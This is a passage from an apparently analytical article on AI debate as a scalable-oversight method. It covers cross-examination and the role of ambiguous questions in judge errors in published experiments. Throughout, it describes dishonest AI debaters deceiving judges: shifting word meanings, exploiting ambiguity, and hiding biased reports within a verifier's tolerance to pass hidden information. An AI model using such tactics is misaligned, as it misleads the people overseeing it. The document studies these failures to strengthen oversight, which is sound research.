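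But the short description fits a vast number of exact states. Some may follow from the start of the run and others may lead to the claimed result, even if none does both. Whichever half of the run the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can choose an exact state that makes that half look correct.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask copies of the other debater, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of the run's halfway state. If the copies base their answers on one exact state, those answers determine it, and one half of the run must contain an error. The debate then focuses on that half and repeats the process until a single step remains, small enough for the judge to check. If the copies aren't using any particular state, repeated questions about the same bit will produce contradictory answers.

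In complexity theory terms, adding cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the result and describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking whether a proposition is true or false. If the aim is to fix a meaning, the proposition has to be chosen carefully. Answering "Is 5 between 5 and 10?" commits the memory-erased copy to a view on whether endpoints count, which answering "true" to "there are two primes between 5 and 10" does not.

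The theoretical result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, an assumption Barnes called totally unreasonable in the interview with Filan. Real debaters can produce an argument so long that neither side can find the false step, even when both know what every step means, and cross-examination doesn't help with that.

### What has to go right

The copies must not be able to communicate, and the question must not reveal too much about the later debate. The theory also assumes the honest debater can predict what the copies will say. This matters little in the prime-number debate, where a few questions cover everything, but in the giant computation nobody could ask about every bit, so the honest debater has to know which bits to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assumed that the two debaters, as copies of one model, would each know everything the other knew. A commenter on the post objected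 that a debater might sensibly spend all its effort on its own case and learn little about its opponent's. Someone replied that both debaters could run on the same network and share its internal activations, but was fairly uncertain about this.

Someone also has to notice that a word needs defining. An honest debater who has never thought about the air's effect on an iceberg's weight will not ask which kind of weight the opponent means.

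Exposing a shift in meaning only helps if the judge understands the contradiction and cares about it. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so anyone caught changing a definition should lose. Real judges may be more lenient. The judge in "The Spy in the Elevator" still favoured the wrong answer after the consultant had openly narrowed "never leaves". There was no opponent to point out the change, and an honest debater quoting two incompatible definitions side by side would probably have done better.

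### Can loose wording trap an honest debater?

A rule that punishes inconsistency could also punish honest people, because they use words loosely too. One commenter imagined a sound argument in which *x* stands for 4 in one place and 2 in another because somebody has squared it, but thought the surrounding text would make the meaning clear. That seems right when the judge reads the whole debate, but less reassuring in a recursive debate, where the judge may see only a small part of the argument.

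The dishonest side could exploit the rule that lets a debater ask a question ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer. Suppose an honest debater's copies word an answer misleadingly 2% of the time. Over ten questions, the chance of at least one misleading answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The judge would see that answer without the nine good ones. Showing all ten would mostly solve this, though it would take more of the judge's time.

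Most of the objections in the comments concerned a version for human debaters, who can't be copied. Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes for copying. The first relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters would go back to the earlier round, agree on the answer and replay the debate from there. The second used teams of two. The partner of the debater under questioning would see only the earlier part of the debate and the debater's notes, and would answer the same question. The challenger's partner would then try to guess which answer came from the person who had not seen the rest. A correct guess would win the whole debate. The researchers had not tested this version.

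A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team should issue a challenge as soon as it thinks its chance of persuading the judge has fallen below 50%. A dishonest team with a 20% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% without finding anything wrong in the other side's answers. For the proposal to work, a baseless challenge would have to fail nearly every time.

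Another suggestion was to ask yes-or-no questions and let the challenger win if the two partners answered differently. The person who suggested it acknowledged that a challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might disagree, like an elaborate version of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. A second commenter worried that dishonest partners would agree to say "yes" to everything. The reply was that a challenger could word the question so that "yes" was damaging. Yes-or-no questions also expose fewer tricks than open questions, but with open questions somebody has to decide whether two differently worded answers disagree, and whether the difference matters. "Dog" and "canine", for example, are usually the same answer.

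Using copies of an AI system avoids the guessing game, but obscure questions are still risky because an honest model may well answer a strange question differently on different runs. The judge then has to decide whether the inconsistency is relevant to the dispute, which may be hard for someone who doesn't understand the subject.

### Tests with language models

Cross-examination is easy to carry out with language models, because a researcher can give the model the transcript up to a statement and ask what that statement means. However, no published experiment appears to have measured whether this stops AI debaters from shifting meanings. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but gave no figures for accuracy with and without it. The protocols compared in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* do not include cross-examination.

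*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, proposed borrowing cross-examination from American school and college debating. The author then came across Barnes's work and added that it would be interesting to revisit it with today's models. In the school version, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes after each long opening speech. This is weaker than Barnes's version because the speaker remembers everything and can choose definitions with the rest of the debate in mind, but it would still get some definitions on record before the rebuttals begin.

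Researchers who replied to the post were doubtful about copying human formats. One, David Africa, warned that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse theoretically and may weaken training in which a model debates itself. Africa, who had run a few experiments, also said that AI debaters tend to agree too readily. If so, a leading question might draw a damaging concession from an honest debater as easily as from a dishonest one.

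The most relevant recent result is theoretical. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a form of debate with cross-examination in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other may dispute any of them. The verifier rejects a disputed report only if it differs from a sampled estimate by more than a fixed tolerance, so a debater can bias every report a little and still win. The biases can carry information about a hidden matter unrelated to the question, and their total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check that compares reports across several rounds to catch a persistent bias.

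The model has no ambiguous words, and the debater's biases do not produce a wrong verdict, so it applies to shifting meanings only by analogy. A judge also has to tolerate small differences in wording, or saying "dog" in one answer and "canine" in another would count as a contradiction. That tolerance may leave a careful debater room to shift a meaning slightly.

### When the question itself is ambiguous

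Cross-examination catches debaters who need a word to mean two things, but if the question already has two readings, a dishonest debater may need only one. In "The Cool War", they can say from the beginning that "why" asks for the motive Pashkov stated during the sale, and ten copies of the debater would all give the same answer. In "The Five Hells of Orion", they can consistently count surprise as a kind of excitement. Cross-examination would reveal these definitions, and a judge might find them strained, but it would not expose a contradiction.

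Cross-examination might have helped more in the AI debate on "The Cool War", where the dishonest debater added the frame-up to its own account partway through. If a copy of that debater from the opening round had been asked whether Pashkov expected the Cubans to use the weapons near the United States, it would probably have said yes. That answer is hard to reconcile with a plan to have the Cubans arrested. The question would still have been ambiguous, but the dishonest debater would have had to stick to one account of the plan.

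Barnes and colleagues kept ambiguous questions out of their debates where they could. When they tried to construct dishonest arguments for several promising physics problems, they found a reasonable case for a different answer, which showed that the problems were underspecified. They hoped to fix such problems by rewording them, and looked for questions with one answer that was clearly right to anyone who understood the physics.

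In the comments, one of the researchers considered extending the method to questions. A question written by a debater during the debate could mean whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it. The researcher was less sure about the main question, which comes from a person. That person would have to clarify it, and it was unclear whether its meaning should include things the person did not know when asking. The person who wrote the "Muck Man" question about the "primary benefit" could presumably have said whose benefit they had in mind, but the debaters had no way to ask.

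## Do ambiguous questions cause more than their share of judge errors?

Cross-examination cannot repair a question that was ambiguous before the debate began, and a dishonest debater can obviously exploit such a question. It therefore matters how many wrong verdicts ambiguous questions cause. The most detailed published figures, from the New York experiment, are consistent with anything from no more than their share of judge errors to about half of all errors.

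### What "more than their share" means

Suppose one debate in ten is about an ambiguous question. If judges handle these questions as well as any others, about one error in ten will come from them. They cause more than their share only if judges get them wrong more often than other questions. By Bayes' rule, we can measure this in two equivalent ways:

$$\frac{P(\text{ambiguous}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{ambiguous})}=\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{ambiguous})}{P(\text{error})}$$

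The left side divides ambiguous questions' share of the errors by their share of the debates. The right side divides the judges' error rate on ambiguous questions by their error rate overall. If the ratio is 1, judges get ambiguous questions wrong as often as the rest. If it is 2, they get ambiguous questions wrong twice as often as they do questions overall.

To measure this ratio, we have to check for ambiguity in the debates the judge got right as well as the ones the judge got wrong, using the same standard for both. If 40% of wrong verdicts involved an ambiguous question, that would be striking if 10% of all debates had such questions, but unremarkable if 40% did.

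Judges get some clear questions wrong, and they would presumably get some ambiguous ones wrong for the same reasons. Only the additional errors on ambiguous questions can be attributed to the ambiguity.

### How the researchers explained the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate and human consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged each with the causes they saw. They used fifteen tags, and a session could have several. The table shows the four tags that concern the question or its answer key, along with the most common tag for debates, which concerns evidence.

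| Tag | What it covers | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad question | A false presupposition, or a plainly wrong answer | 13% | 4% |
| Judge misinterpreted question | The judge misread or misunderstood it | 17% | 4% |
| Focuses on semantics | The question turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Correct answer is implicit | The answer takes large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% | 8% |
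| Suboptimal honest evidence use | The honest debater left out important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |

These percentages represent very few sessions. They are consistent with totals of 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, as are the accuracy figures (84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies). So 13% of the wrong debates is three debates, 17% is four, 8% is two and 4% is one. If the researchers had classified one debate differently, a figure would have changed by four percentage points.

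We also can't add the percentages up, because the tags overlap. The 24 wrong debates have about 58 tags in total, or 2.4 each. The four question-related tags account for ten of those. If no debate had more than one of these tags, ten debates had a question-related problem. If the tags overlapped as much as possible, only four did. So the share of wrong debates with such a problem is between 17% and 42%. For consultancies, the same reasoning gives two to four sessions, or 8% to 16%.

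Of the four tags, "focuses on semantics" is the closest to "ambiguous", though none matches exactly. The researchers applied it to two debates. "Bad question" covers false presuppositions and wrong answer keys, which can occur in clear questions. "Judge misinterpreted question" may describe a careless judge and a well-written question. An answer that is only implicit in the story may just be hard to find.

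Other causes were much more common. Besides the honest debater's poor use of evidence, the researchers found that the judge had missed a clear argument in 38% of the debates that were judged wrongly and had followed a false intuition in 29%. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or right after switching sides. Khan and colleagues, whose questions had all been rated unambiguous, also blamed the honest debater's choice of evidence for most of the errors in their debates.

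Question-related problems contributed to a wrong verdict in between 2.6% and 6.5% of all debates and between 2.1% and 4.2% of all consultancies. With so few cases, these ranges give no reason to think the two formats differ, as they might if having an opponent encouraged quibbling. The table shows a higher percentage for debate because it reports shares of the errors, and consultancies had many more errors of another kind. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

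If debaters in later experiments learn to use evidence better and judges stop ending debates too soon, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from defective questions, even if judges handle those questions as well as before.

### How common were disputed questions?

The tags cover only wrong verdicts, so the share of ambiguous questions overall has to be estimated from feedback forms, on which debaters rated the answer marked correct. The scale ran from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right), with 3 meaning evenly disputable. Debaters gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. Below, a disputed question is one rated 3 or lower.

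Setting the tags against these ratings gives very different answers depending on which tag we match with which rating:

- "Focuses on semantics" applied to 8% of the wrong debates, and debaters called the keyed answer evenly disputable in 10% of cases. That is a ratio of 0.8, so no excess at all.
- "Bad question" applied to 13% of the wrong debates, and debaters rated the keyed answer wrong or more wrong than right in 3% of cases. That is a ratio of about 4.
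- At least one of the four question-related tags applied to between 17% and 42% of the wrong debates, and debaters gave a rating of 3 or lower in 13% of cases. The ratio is somewhere between 1.3 and 3.2.

The ratio of 4 rests on three debates, and the tag also covers false presuppositions, which the form did not ask about. It still looks the most worrying, and it makes sense that judges scored against a wrong answer key would often be marked wrong. The numerators in all of these comparisons come from researchers who knew that a verdict was wrong and were looking for a reason, while the denominators come from debaters answering a different question.

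The 13% denominator is also uncertain, because it seems to be a share of ratings, and each debate had two debaters. If so, the share of debates in which at least one debater disputed the answer key could range from 13%, if the two always agreed, to 26%, if they never both disputed the key to the same question.

### The accuracy ceiling

Michael and colleagues derived their accuracy ceiling of about 92.5% from the same ratings. They counted a rating of 3 as an even chance of a correct key and apparently counted lower ratings as wrong. With the rounded percentages, this gives

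$$0.87 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.03 \times 0 = 0.92$$

The small difference from the published figure is probably due to rounding.

Judges reached 84%, 16 points short of perfect. If the ceiling is right, 7.5 of those points were out of reach because of the questions. That is nearly half of all the errors, or about 12 wrong verdicts in a set of 154 debates. The tags can't account for that many, because the researchers tagged only three debates with "bad question", and the four question-related tags together cover at most ten.

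The table shows what different numbers of errors on disputed questions would imply if 20 of the 154 debates (13%) were about disputed questions and judges made 24 errors in total.

| Errors in the 20 disputed debates | Error rate there | Error rate in the other 134 | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| 6 | 30% | 13% | 25% |
| 12 | 60% | 9% | 50% |

The top row shows what we would see if disputed questions caused only their share of errors. The bottom row shows roughly what the ceiling implies, with judges about six times as likely to err on a disputed question as on any other.

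### Why the ceiling is probably too low

The bottom row depends on the assumption that judges answer evenly disputable questions correctly half the time. They may do better than that by guessing which answer the question writer marked as correct, even when the story supports both.

Before the consultancy on the "primary benefit" of becoming a changeling, one judge tried to guess the answer from what a question writer would be likely to ask. The judge reasoned that nobody would ask the question if the answer were simply superhuman powers. The other option, efficient labour and shorter sentences, also seemed too clever for a question writer to have invented as a distractor. The judge therefore started at 55% for that option, which was the keyed answer. A guess like this helps little on its own, but it can help more once the debaters have described the story and the judge can see what a question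 writer would have noticed in it.

The researchers kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly, which also made the answer key easier to guess. Even when a debater later called such a question evenly disputable, something about it had led all of those annotators to the same answer. A judge who heard a good account of the story had a reasonable chance of reaching that answer too.

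Suppose, for illustration, that judges found the keyed answer 75% of the time when it was disputable and 50% of the time when it was wrong. Disputable answers would then lower accuracy by 2.5 points and wrong ones by 1.5, for a total of 4 points. That is about six wrong debates, as in the middle row of the table, which is within the range of four to ten consistent with the tags. Judges would still get disputed questions wrong about twice as often as the average question.

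The best judges' results also suggest that the ceiling is too low. The top two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. If every debate carried a 7.5% risk of an unavoidable error, that would happen only about 6% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these two judges were picked out afterwards for having done well. They may also have been given few disputed questions.

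The calculation may also err in the other direction. It treats a rating of 4 as meaning the key is fully correct, although a debater who didn't give a 5 presumably had some doubt. A question like the one about Pashkov's motive for selling arms could easily get a 4. If judges are less accurate on such questions, the calculation doesn't capture that loss.

The tags may also undercount the errors that ambiguity contributes to. A researcher who sees that the honest debater lost after leaving out a decisive quotation may not look for another explanation. But the quotation may have been decisive only because the question had two readings and the judge needed help choosing between them. For the human consultancy about Pashkov, the tag "cannot extract key evidence" would be fair but incomplete, because the vague "why" in the question also helped the consultant.

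Judges were wrong in 12% of the human debates in which they finished at least 95% confident, not much lower than the 16% for human debates overall. A judge who sees that both answers are defensible should finish near 50%, so either many errors had nothing to do with ambiguity or the judges did not notice it. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations, so a judge's confidence isn't a reliable way to spot errors on ambiguous questions.

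### Do repeated debates on one question end the same way?

The researchers ran more than one debate on some questions, which offers another way to check whether judges regularly get certain questions wrong. If they do, two debates on the same question should tend to produce verdicts that are both right or both wrong, so verdicts would vary less within a question than across the whole experiment.

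Michael and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then calculated the variance, which measures how mixed the results are. The variance was 0.13 across all human debates and averaged 0.15 among debates on the same question. They found no clear evidence that the choice of question strongly determines the outcome. Human consultancies gave a similar result, with 0.20 overall and 0.21 within questions.

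This is weak evidence against the idea that a small group of bad questions produces most of the errors. The researchers ran the check to see whether they could treat their debates as independent, not to look for ambiguity. It is also poor at detecting ambiguity, because if a question works like a coin flip, two debates on it will disagree half of the time, which adds to the variance within questions. A question with a wrong answer key would be easier to detect, since judges might get it wrong every time.

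We can work out what the ceiling would predict. Suppose judges got half of the evenly disputable questions wrong, all of those with a wrong key, and about 9% of the rest. The variance within questions would then be

$$0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.03 \times 0 + 0.87 \times (0.09 \times 0.91) \approx 0.10$$

compared with 0.13 overall. So even if disputed questions caused half of all the errors, the check would have to detect a drop of about 0.03.

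The paper had little data for this. It averaged 1.45 debates per question, so its 155 debates covered about 107 questions (this table in the paper includes one more debate than the others). If no question had more than two debates, about 48 questions had a pair. A pair that agrees has a sample variance of 0 and a pair that disagrees has a sample variance of 0.5, so an average variance of 0.15 means that about 14 of the 48 pairs disagreed. We would expect 9 or 10 disagreements if the ceiling were right, and about 13 if all questions were equally risky. The result fits equal risk better, but even if the ceiling were right, 14 or more pairs would disagree by chance almost one time in ten.

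### Earlier debates on the same dataset

Two older experiments also used QuALITY questions and had many more judgments, so they might have been able to show whether ambiguous questions cause more than their share of errors. But neither reports how often judges got ambiguous questions wrong.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for each of two answers in up to 500 characters, supported by short quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the quotations and the story. Other judges got the story and the quotations without the arguments, or the story alone. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

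The researchers removed questions that QuALITY's records showed to be ambiguous. Writers had already written arguments for an average of 14.2 questions per story, and 13.3 remained in the final dataset, so roughly 6% were dropped. A pilot group of judges had also rated arguments to determine the writers' bonuses, but the paper gives no separate results for the dropped questions.

It does contain one indirect clue. A wrong answer could be used in a debate if it had fooled most of the timed annotators or if most untimed annotators had named it the best distractor. About half met both conditions. An answer that tempts only people who know the whole story is more likely to be a defensible alternative to the keyed answer, so if ambiguity misleads judges, they should be less accurate on questions with that kind of distractor.

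Judges who saw arguments were slightly less accurate when the distractor had tempted only the untimed annotators (67.7%) than when it had tempted only the timed ones (71.2%). Their error rates were 32.3% and 28.8%, a ratio of 1.1. The arguments do not seem to be the main reason, because the gap in accuracy was larger among judges who saw only the story (62.5% against 70.2%). Parrish and colleagues concluded that writers were probably not finding better arguments for the distractors that tempted only untimed annotators, and said that they had no compelling explanation for the pattern.

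The same figures also provide weak evidence for the opposite. For judges who had the quotations but no arguments, the gap was only 1.7 points (72.3% against 74.0%), and adding the arguments widened it to 3.5 points. We would expect this if writers exploited the more defensible distractors. But the difference is small, the paper reports no test of it, and a tempting distractor is only a rough sign of ambiguity, especially since the researchers had already removed the questions known to be ambiguous.

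The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes and let them abstain. With only a weak incentive to abstain, judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%. Judges who saw only the quotations did slightly better, with 74.8% right and 17.5% wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant.

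To see what the writers were doing, the researchers read four randomly chosen stories and all the arguments about them. They noticed two kinds of questions. In the first, the answer marked correct was clearly right and the other was false. Writers defending the false answer had to lie or take facts out of context, which put them at a strong disadvantage. The second kind called for interpretation, such as describing the mood of the story. Both answers to these questions could be correct, with one better or more complete, and the two sides' arguments seemed more evenly matched. Several of the researchers thought these questions might be debatable.

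Parrish and colleagues suspected that this second group made debate especially difficult. Their description of how the dishonest side's disadvantage disappears is useful because they had read the stories and compared many arguments. But they did not report how many questions were in each group or how often judges got them wrong. They rated the quality of the arguments, which averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the keyed answer and 7.2 for the other, but gave no separate averages for the debatable questions, where the gap should have been smallest.

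Even a clear result from these experiments might not carry over to the New York debates. Their judges could not question the debaters, so a judge confused about what a question meant could only search the story for the relevant passage.

### The missing comparison

The most direct test is to divide the New York debates into those on disputed and undisputed questions and count the wrong verdicts in each group. The data needed should be in New York University's public archive, under the title *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023), but nobody appears to have published the comparison.

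With 24 errors, the test could detect a large effect but might miss a moderate one. Suppose again that 20 of the 154 debates were about disputed questions. If judges got these wrong no more often than the others, we would expect about three errors among them. Chance alone would produce six or more about 6% of the time and seven or more about 2% of the time, so seven errors would be fairly good evidence of an excess. The twelve errors implied by the ceiling would be very strong evidence. But if judges were only twice as likely as usual to get a disputed question wrong, we would expect about six errors, which could easily be inconclusive. Repeated debates on the same question would add a little more uncertainty.

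The debaters' ratings are also a risky way to decide which questions were disputed, because losing debaters have a motive to blame the question. If honest debaters blamed it when they lost, disputed ratings would be more common in debates the judge got wrong, even if ambiguity had no effect on the judge. But dishonest debaters lost far more often, in about 130 debates compared with 24. If they also blamed the question, many questions would look disputed in debates the judge got right, which would hide a real effect. Without the data, we can't tell which bias is larger.

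Ratings from people who did not know the result would avoid this. QuALITY's clarity ratings are one source, since they predate the debates. Michael and colleagues did not require every annotator to rate a question as clear, so some of their questions probably had at least one annotator who found a problem. For questions that were debated twice, researchers could compare the debaters' ratings from one debate with the verdict in the other.

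Further answers on the feedback form could help separate ambiguity from other causes of judge errors. Debaters rated how much good evidence the story contained for each answer and how well each side had used it. If the story strongly supported both answers, the question was probably arguable, whereas strong evidence for the keyed answer that the honest debater barely used suggests that the debater made a mistake. Debaters and judges also rated how much each debater had argued about facts and how much about semantics. Comparing those ratings between right and wrong verdicts would show whether dishonest debaters win more often when they argue about semantics.

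Even then, disputed questions might produce more errors for another reason. Questions about motives, moods and titles tend to be arguable, but they may also take more evidence to answer, which gives an honest debater more chances to leave something out. A new experiment could separate these explanations by running debates on an ambiguous question and on a reworded version with only one reading, keeping the story and the two answers the same. For "Muck Man", the reworded question might ask for the primary benefit to the convicts who volunteer. If judges made fewer mistakes on the reworded questions, ambiguity would be the likely cause.

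## What does filtering out ambiguous questions achieve?

Rewording ambiguous questions takes work, so debate researchers usually discard them before the experiment begins. Khan and colleagues used one of the strictest filters, and their human judges chose the keyed answer in 88% of debates. The filter probably removed most questions that had a wrong key or two equally good answers. But nobody has measured how much accuracy it added, and judges still made dozens of errors on questions that every careful reader had called clear.

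### How the filter works

Khan and colleagues started with QuALITY's questions about science-fiction stories and kept a question only if it met five conditions:

1. Every untimed annotator chose the keyed answer.
2. Fewer than half of the timed annotators chose it.
3. Every untimed annotator rated the question as answerable and unambiguous.
4. The untimed annotators gave it an average context rating of at least 1.5, where the lowest rating means that a sentence or two of the story is enough to answer it and the highest means that a reader needs most or all of the story.
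5. The question writer had marked the same answer as the annotators.

For the experiments with human judges, they also read each question with its keyed answer and best distractor, and removed any question that no longer made sense with two options, such as one whose answer was "all of the above".

The conditions about timed annotators and context are meant to make the questions hard. They may also let in some ambiguity, since an answer is more open to interpretation when no single passage settles it. The other three conditions limit ambiguity by requiring people to agree.

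Agreement is a demanding test for a question with two equally good answers. Suppose each annotator is as likely to choose one as the other. With three annotators, the chance that all of them choose the writer's answer is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

and with five it is 1/32. QuALITY's training questions had three untimed annotators each and its development questions had five, so the same rule is much stricter for the development questions. It is weaker against a second answer that only some readers prefer. If one careful reader in five would choose it, three annotators will still all choose the keyed answer about half of the time.

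Michael and colleagues don't mention the clarity rating when describing how they selected questions, though the dataset itself leaves out questions that most untimed annotators rated as unclear.

| Requirement | Khan and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All untimed annotators chose the keyed answer | Yes | Yes |
| Most timed annotators missed it | Yes | Yes |
| All untimed annotators rated the question as clear | Yes | Not mentioned |
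| Readers need more than a sentence or two | Average rating of 1.5 or more | Yes |
| The writer marked the same answer | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Researchers checked the two remaining options | For human judges | Not mentioned |

The difference in the third row could affect many questions. Training questions stayed in QuALITY only if at most one of their three ratings was "unclear". Among hard questions, 7.2% of ratings were "unclear". If that rate holds for the hard training questions, about 22% of them (3 × 7.2%) had one such rating. Khan and colleagues removed all of these, whereas the New York experiment could include any whose annotators had all chosen the keyed answer.

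A question can have a second defensible answer or a wrong answer key even if every annotator rated it as clear. Annotators rated a question as clear by ticking a statement that "there is a single answer choice that is the most correct", and the questions from "The Cool War" and "Rx" could both meet that standard.

The rule also removes some sound questions, because one careless "unclear" rating disqualifies a question. Individual annotators disagreed with the majority's clarity rating 7.4% of the time, and some of those disagreements must have been mistakes.

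### What went wrong on the questions that passed

Khan and colleagues ran their main experiment in the winter of 2023–24. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. For each turn, the model wrote sixteen candidate arguments, and another copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Twenty-one people judged debates and consultancies on 47 questions and gave 953 verdicts. They chose the answer marked correct 88% of the time in debate and 78% of the time in consultancy.

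For each of the 161 wrong verdicts, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then tagged the causes. The percentages they report fit 57 wrong debates and 104 wrong consultancies. These were the most common tags for debates:

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Number that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% | 38 |
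| The honest debater did not respond adequately to the opponent | 26% | 15 |
| The keyed answer is difficult to demonstrate via quotes | 26% | 15 |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% | 14 |
| The keyed answer is implicit, and takes large inferences or guesses | 14% | 8 |
| The debate is difficult to follow | 9% | 5 |

Khan and colleagues have no tags for bad questions, misread questions or questions that depend on semantics, although Michael and colleagues had used all three. The rest of the list closely follows the one Michael and colleagues used, so Khan and colleagues would probably have kept those tags if they had needed them. We would expect the tags to be missing if the filter worked. However, researchers who have just selected questions for clarity may also be less inclined to blame the question.

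The filter still lets through questions whose answers are implicit or hard to quote. The tags for these two problems apply to between 15 and 23 of the 57 wrong debates, depending on how much they overlap. Such questions can pass the filter because annotators who have read the whole story can agree on an answer that no passage states. The judge sees only a 900-word transcript, and 81% of the judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations. If the honest debater can't quote the answer, the dishonest debater can tell the judge that the story never says it. The judge may then have as much trouble with the question as with an ambiguous one, even though it is clear to anyone who knows the story.

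Another test suggests that the dishonest side still benefits from arguing in its own words after ambiguous questions are filtered out. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments. The test doesn't show how much of this harm to accuracy came from arguments about meaning rather than false or misleading claims about the story.

### Did the filter raise accuracy?

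Judges reached 88% in this experiment and 84% in the human debates in New York. The filter could explain the whole gap. Suppose judges are right 88% of the time on clear questions and 50% of the time on disputed ones, and that 13% of questions are disputed, as the New York debaters' ratings suggest. Overall accuracy would then be

$$0.87 \times 0.88 + 0.13 \times 0.50 \approx 0.83$$

But almost everything else differed between the two experiments. In New York, students and researchers wrote the debates and took turns as judges, and the judge decided when to stop. Khan and colleagues used an AI system set up to be persuasive, and fixed the length at three rounds. The fixed length alone would have prevented some of the New York errors, since judges there often stopped too early.

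Khan and colleagues had also selected their judges, keeping the 21 of 30 people who agreed best with other judges and wrote the best explanations. They used these criteria to avoid selecting judges by their scores, but the selection may have worked as a second filter against ambiguity, because a person who often interprets questions in an unusual way will disagree with the others.

Chance could also explain the gap. With 154 debates, the New York figure of 84% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Before their main experiment, Khan and colleagues ran several smaller ones with the same filter but different questions, prompts and versions of the debaters. In those experiments, accuracy in debates where the judge only read the transcript ranged from 86% to 92%, a wider spread than the gap.

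Consultancy results offer a rough check on the filter's effect. Questions with a bad answer key should lower accuracy in both debate and consultancy, so removing them should raise it in both. Judges were right in 80% of the New York consultancies with GPT-4 and in 78% of the consultancies on filtered questions. The lack of improvement doesn't rule out a large effect, because the later consultants were better at persuading people of wrong answers, which would have lowered accuracy. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to run the same debaters and judges on questions that pass it and questions that fail it.

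### How many unclear questions were left?

Khan and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts on the same question, which gives some idea of how many misleading questions remained. The most successful methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. One version squared each judge's confidence first. With six votes, these methods raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. On 47 questions, that leaves roughly one or two that misled most of the judges.

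If judges made mistakes independently and had the same 12% chance of getting each question wrong, a simple majority of six would be right almost 99% of the time. Cancelling out scattered mistakes would therefore explain nearly all of the improvement, and there is little sign of a large group of questions that judges consistently got wrong.

Pooling can hide unclear questions, though. If a question misleads three judges in ten, a majority vote of six judges will be wrong only about 16% of the time, counting ties as coin flips, so the question would look fine after pooling. Pooling would also help judges guess the answer key. In a separate test on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers chose the keyed answer 60% of the time, which suggests that the wording sometimes gave it away.

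The judges whose votes were combined had not all read the same debate. The honest debater might miss the best quotation in one debate but find it in another, so pooling votes corrects for debaters' mistakes as well as judges'. Khan and colleagues say they don't know which correction contributed more. When they had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate several times and took a majority vote, errors fell by only 19%, compared with well over half for people. The difference may be because the people had read different debates, or because one model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

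Forty-seven questions are also too few to estimate precisely how many unclear ones the filter lets through. Even if 7.5% of the questions that pass were impossible to judge correctly, a set of 47 would contain two or fewer such questions about 30% of the time.

The other clue is that GPT-4-Turbo chose the keyed answer 92.5% of the time when it could read the full story, compared with 75.6% when it relied on a debate. The first figure happens to match the accuracy ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated from debaters' ratings, but the two measure different things. GPT-4-Turbo's errors could come from unclear questions, wrong keys or misreading a long story. Misreading probably explains many of them, since the pooled human judges did better without access to the story. The newer model that Eltahir and colleagues tested also did better, though on a different selection of questions.

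A better test would be to give the stories and the filtered questions to new readers with plenty of time. Khan and colleagues didn't run this test, but assumed that such readers would score at least 89%, the figure for fresh readers on all of QuALITY's hard questions, because the filtered questions had passed a stricter selection. That is reasonable, but some of the unanimous agreement used to select the questions must have been luck, so new readers would not agree unanimously on every question.

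### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback is that fewer questions remain. The development set has 873 hard questions about science-fiction stories, and Khan and colleagues used 291 of them, exactly a third. They used 400 of the 1,056 in the training set, though because the number is so round, these may be only a sample of the questions that passed. The clarity rating caused only part of this loss, since the conditions about context and unanimous answers also removed questions.

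The loss of questions hardly mattered for the experiments with human judges. Each story could supply only one question, because a person who has judged one question about a story already knows some of its plot. Nearly all of the 204 stories in the two sets still had at least one question that passed the filter, which left 200 usable questions. The loss matters more to researchers who train AI debaters, because training uses far more questions and a model can be shown the same story more than once.

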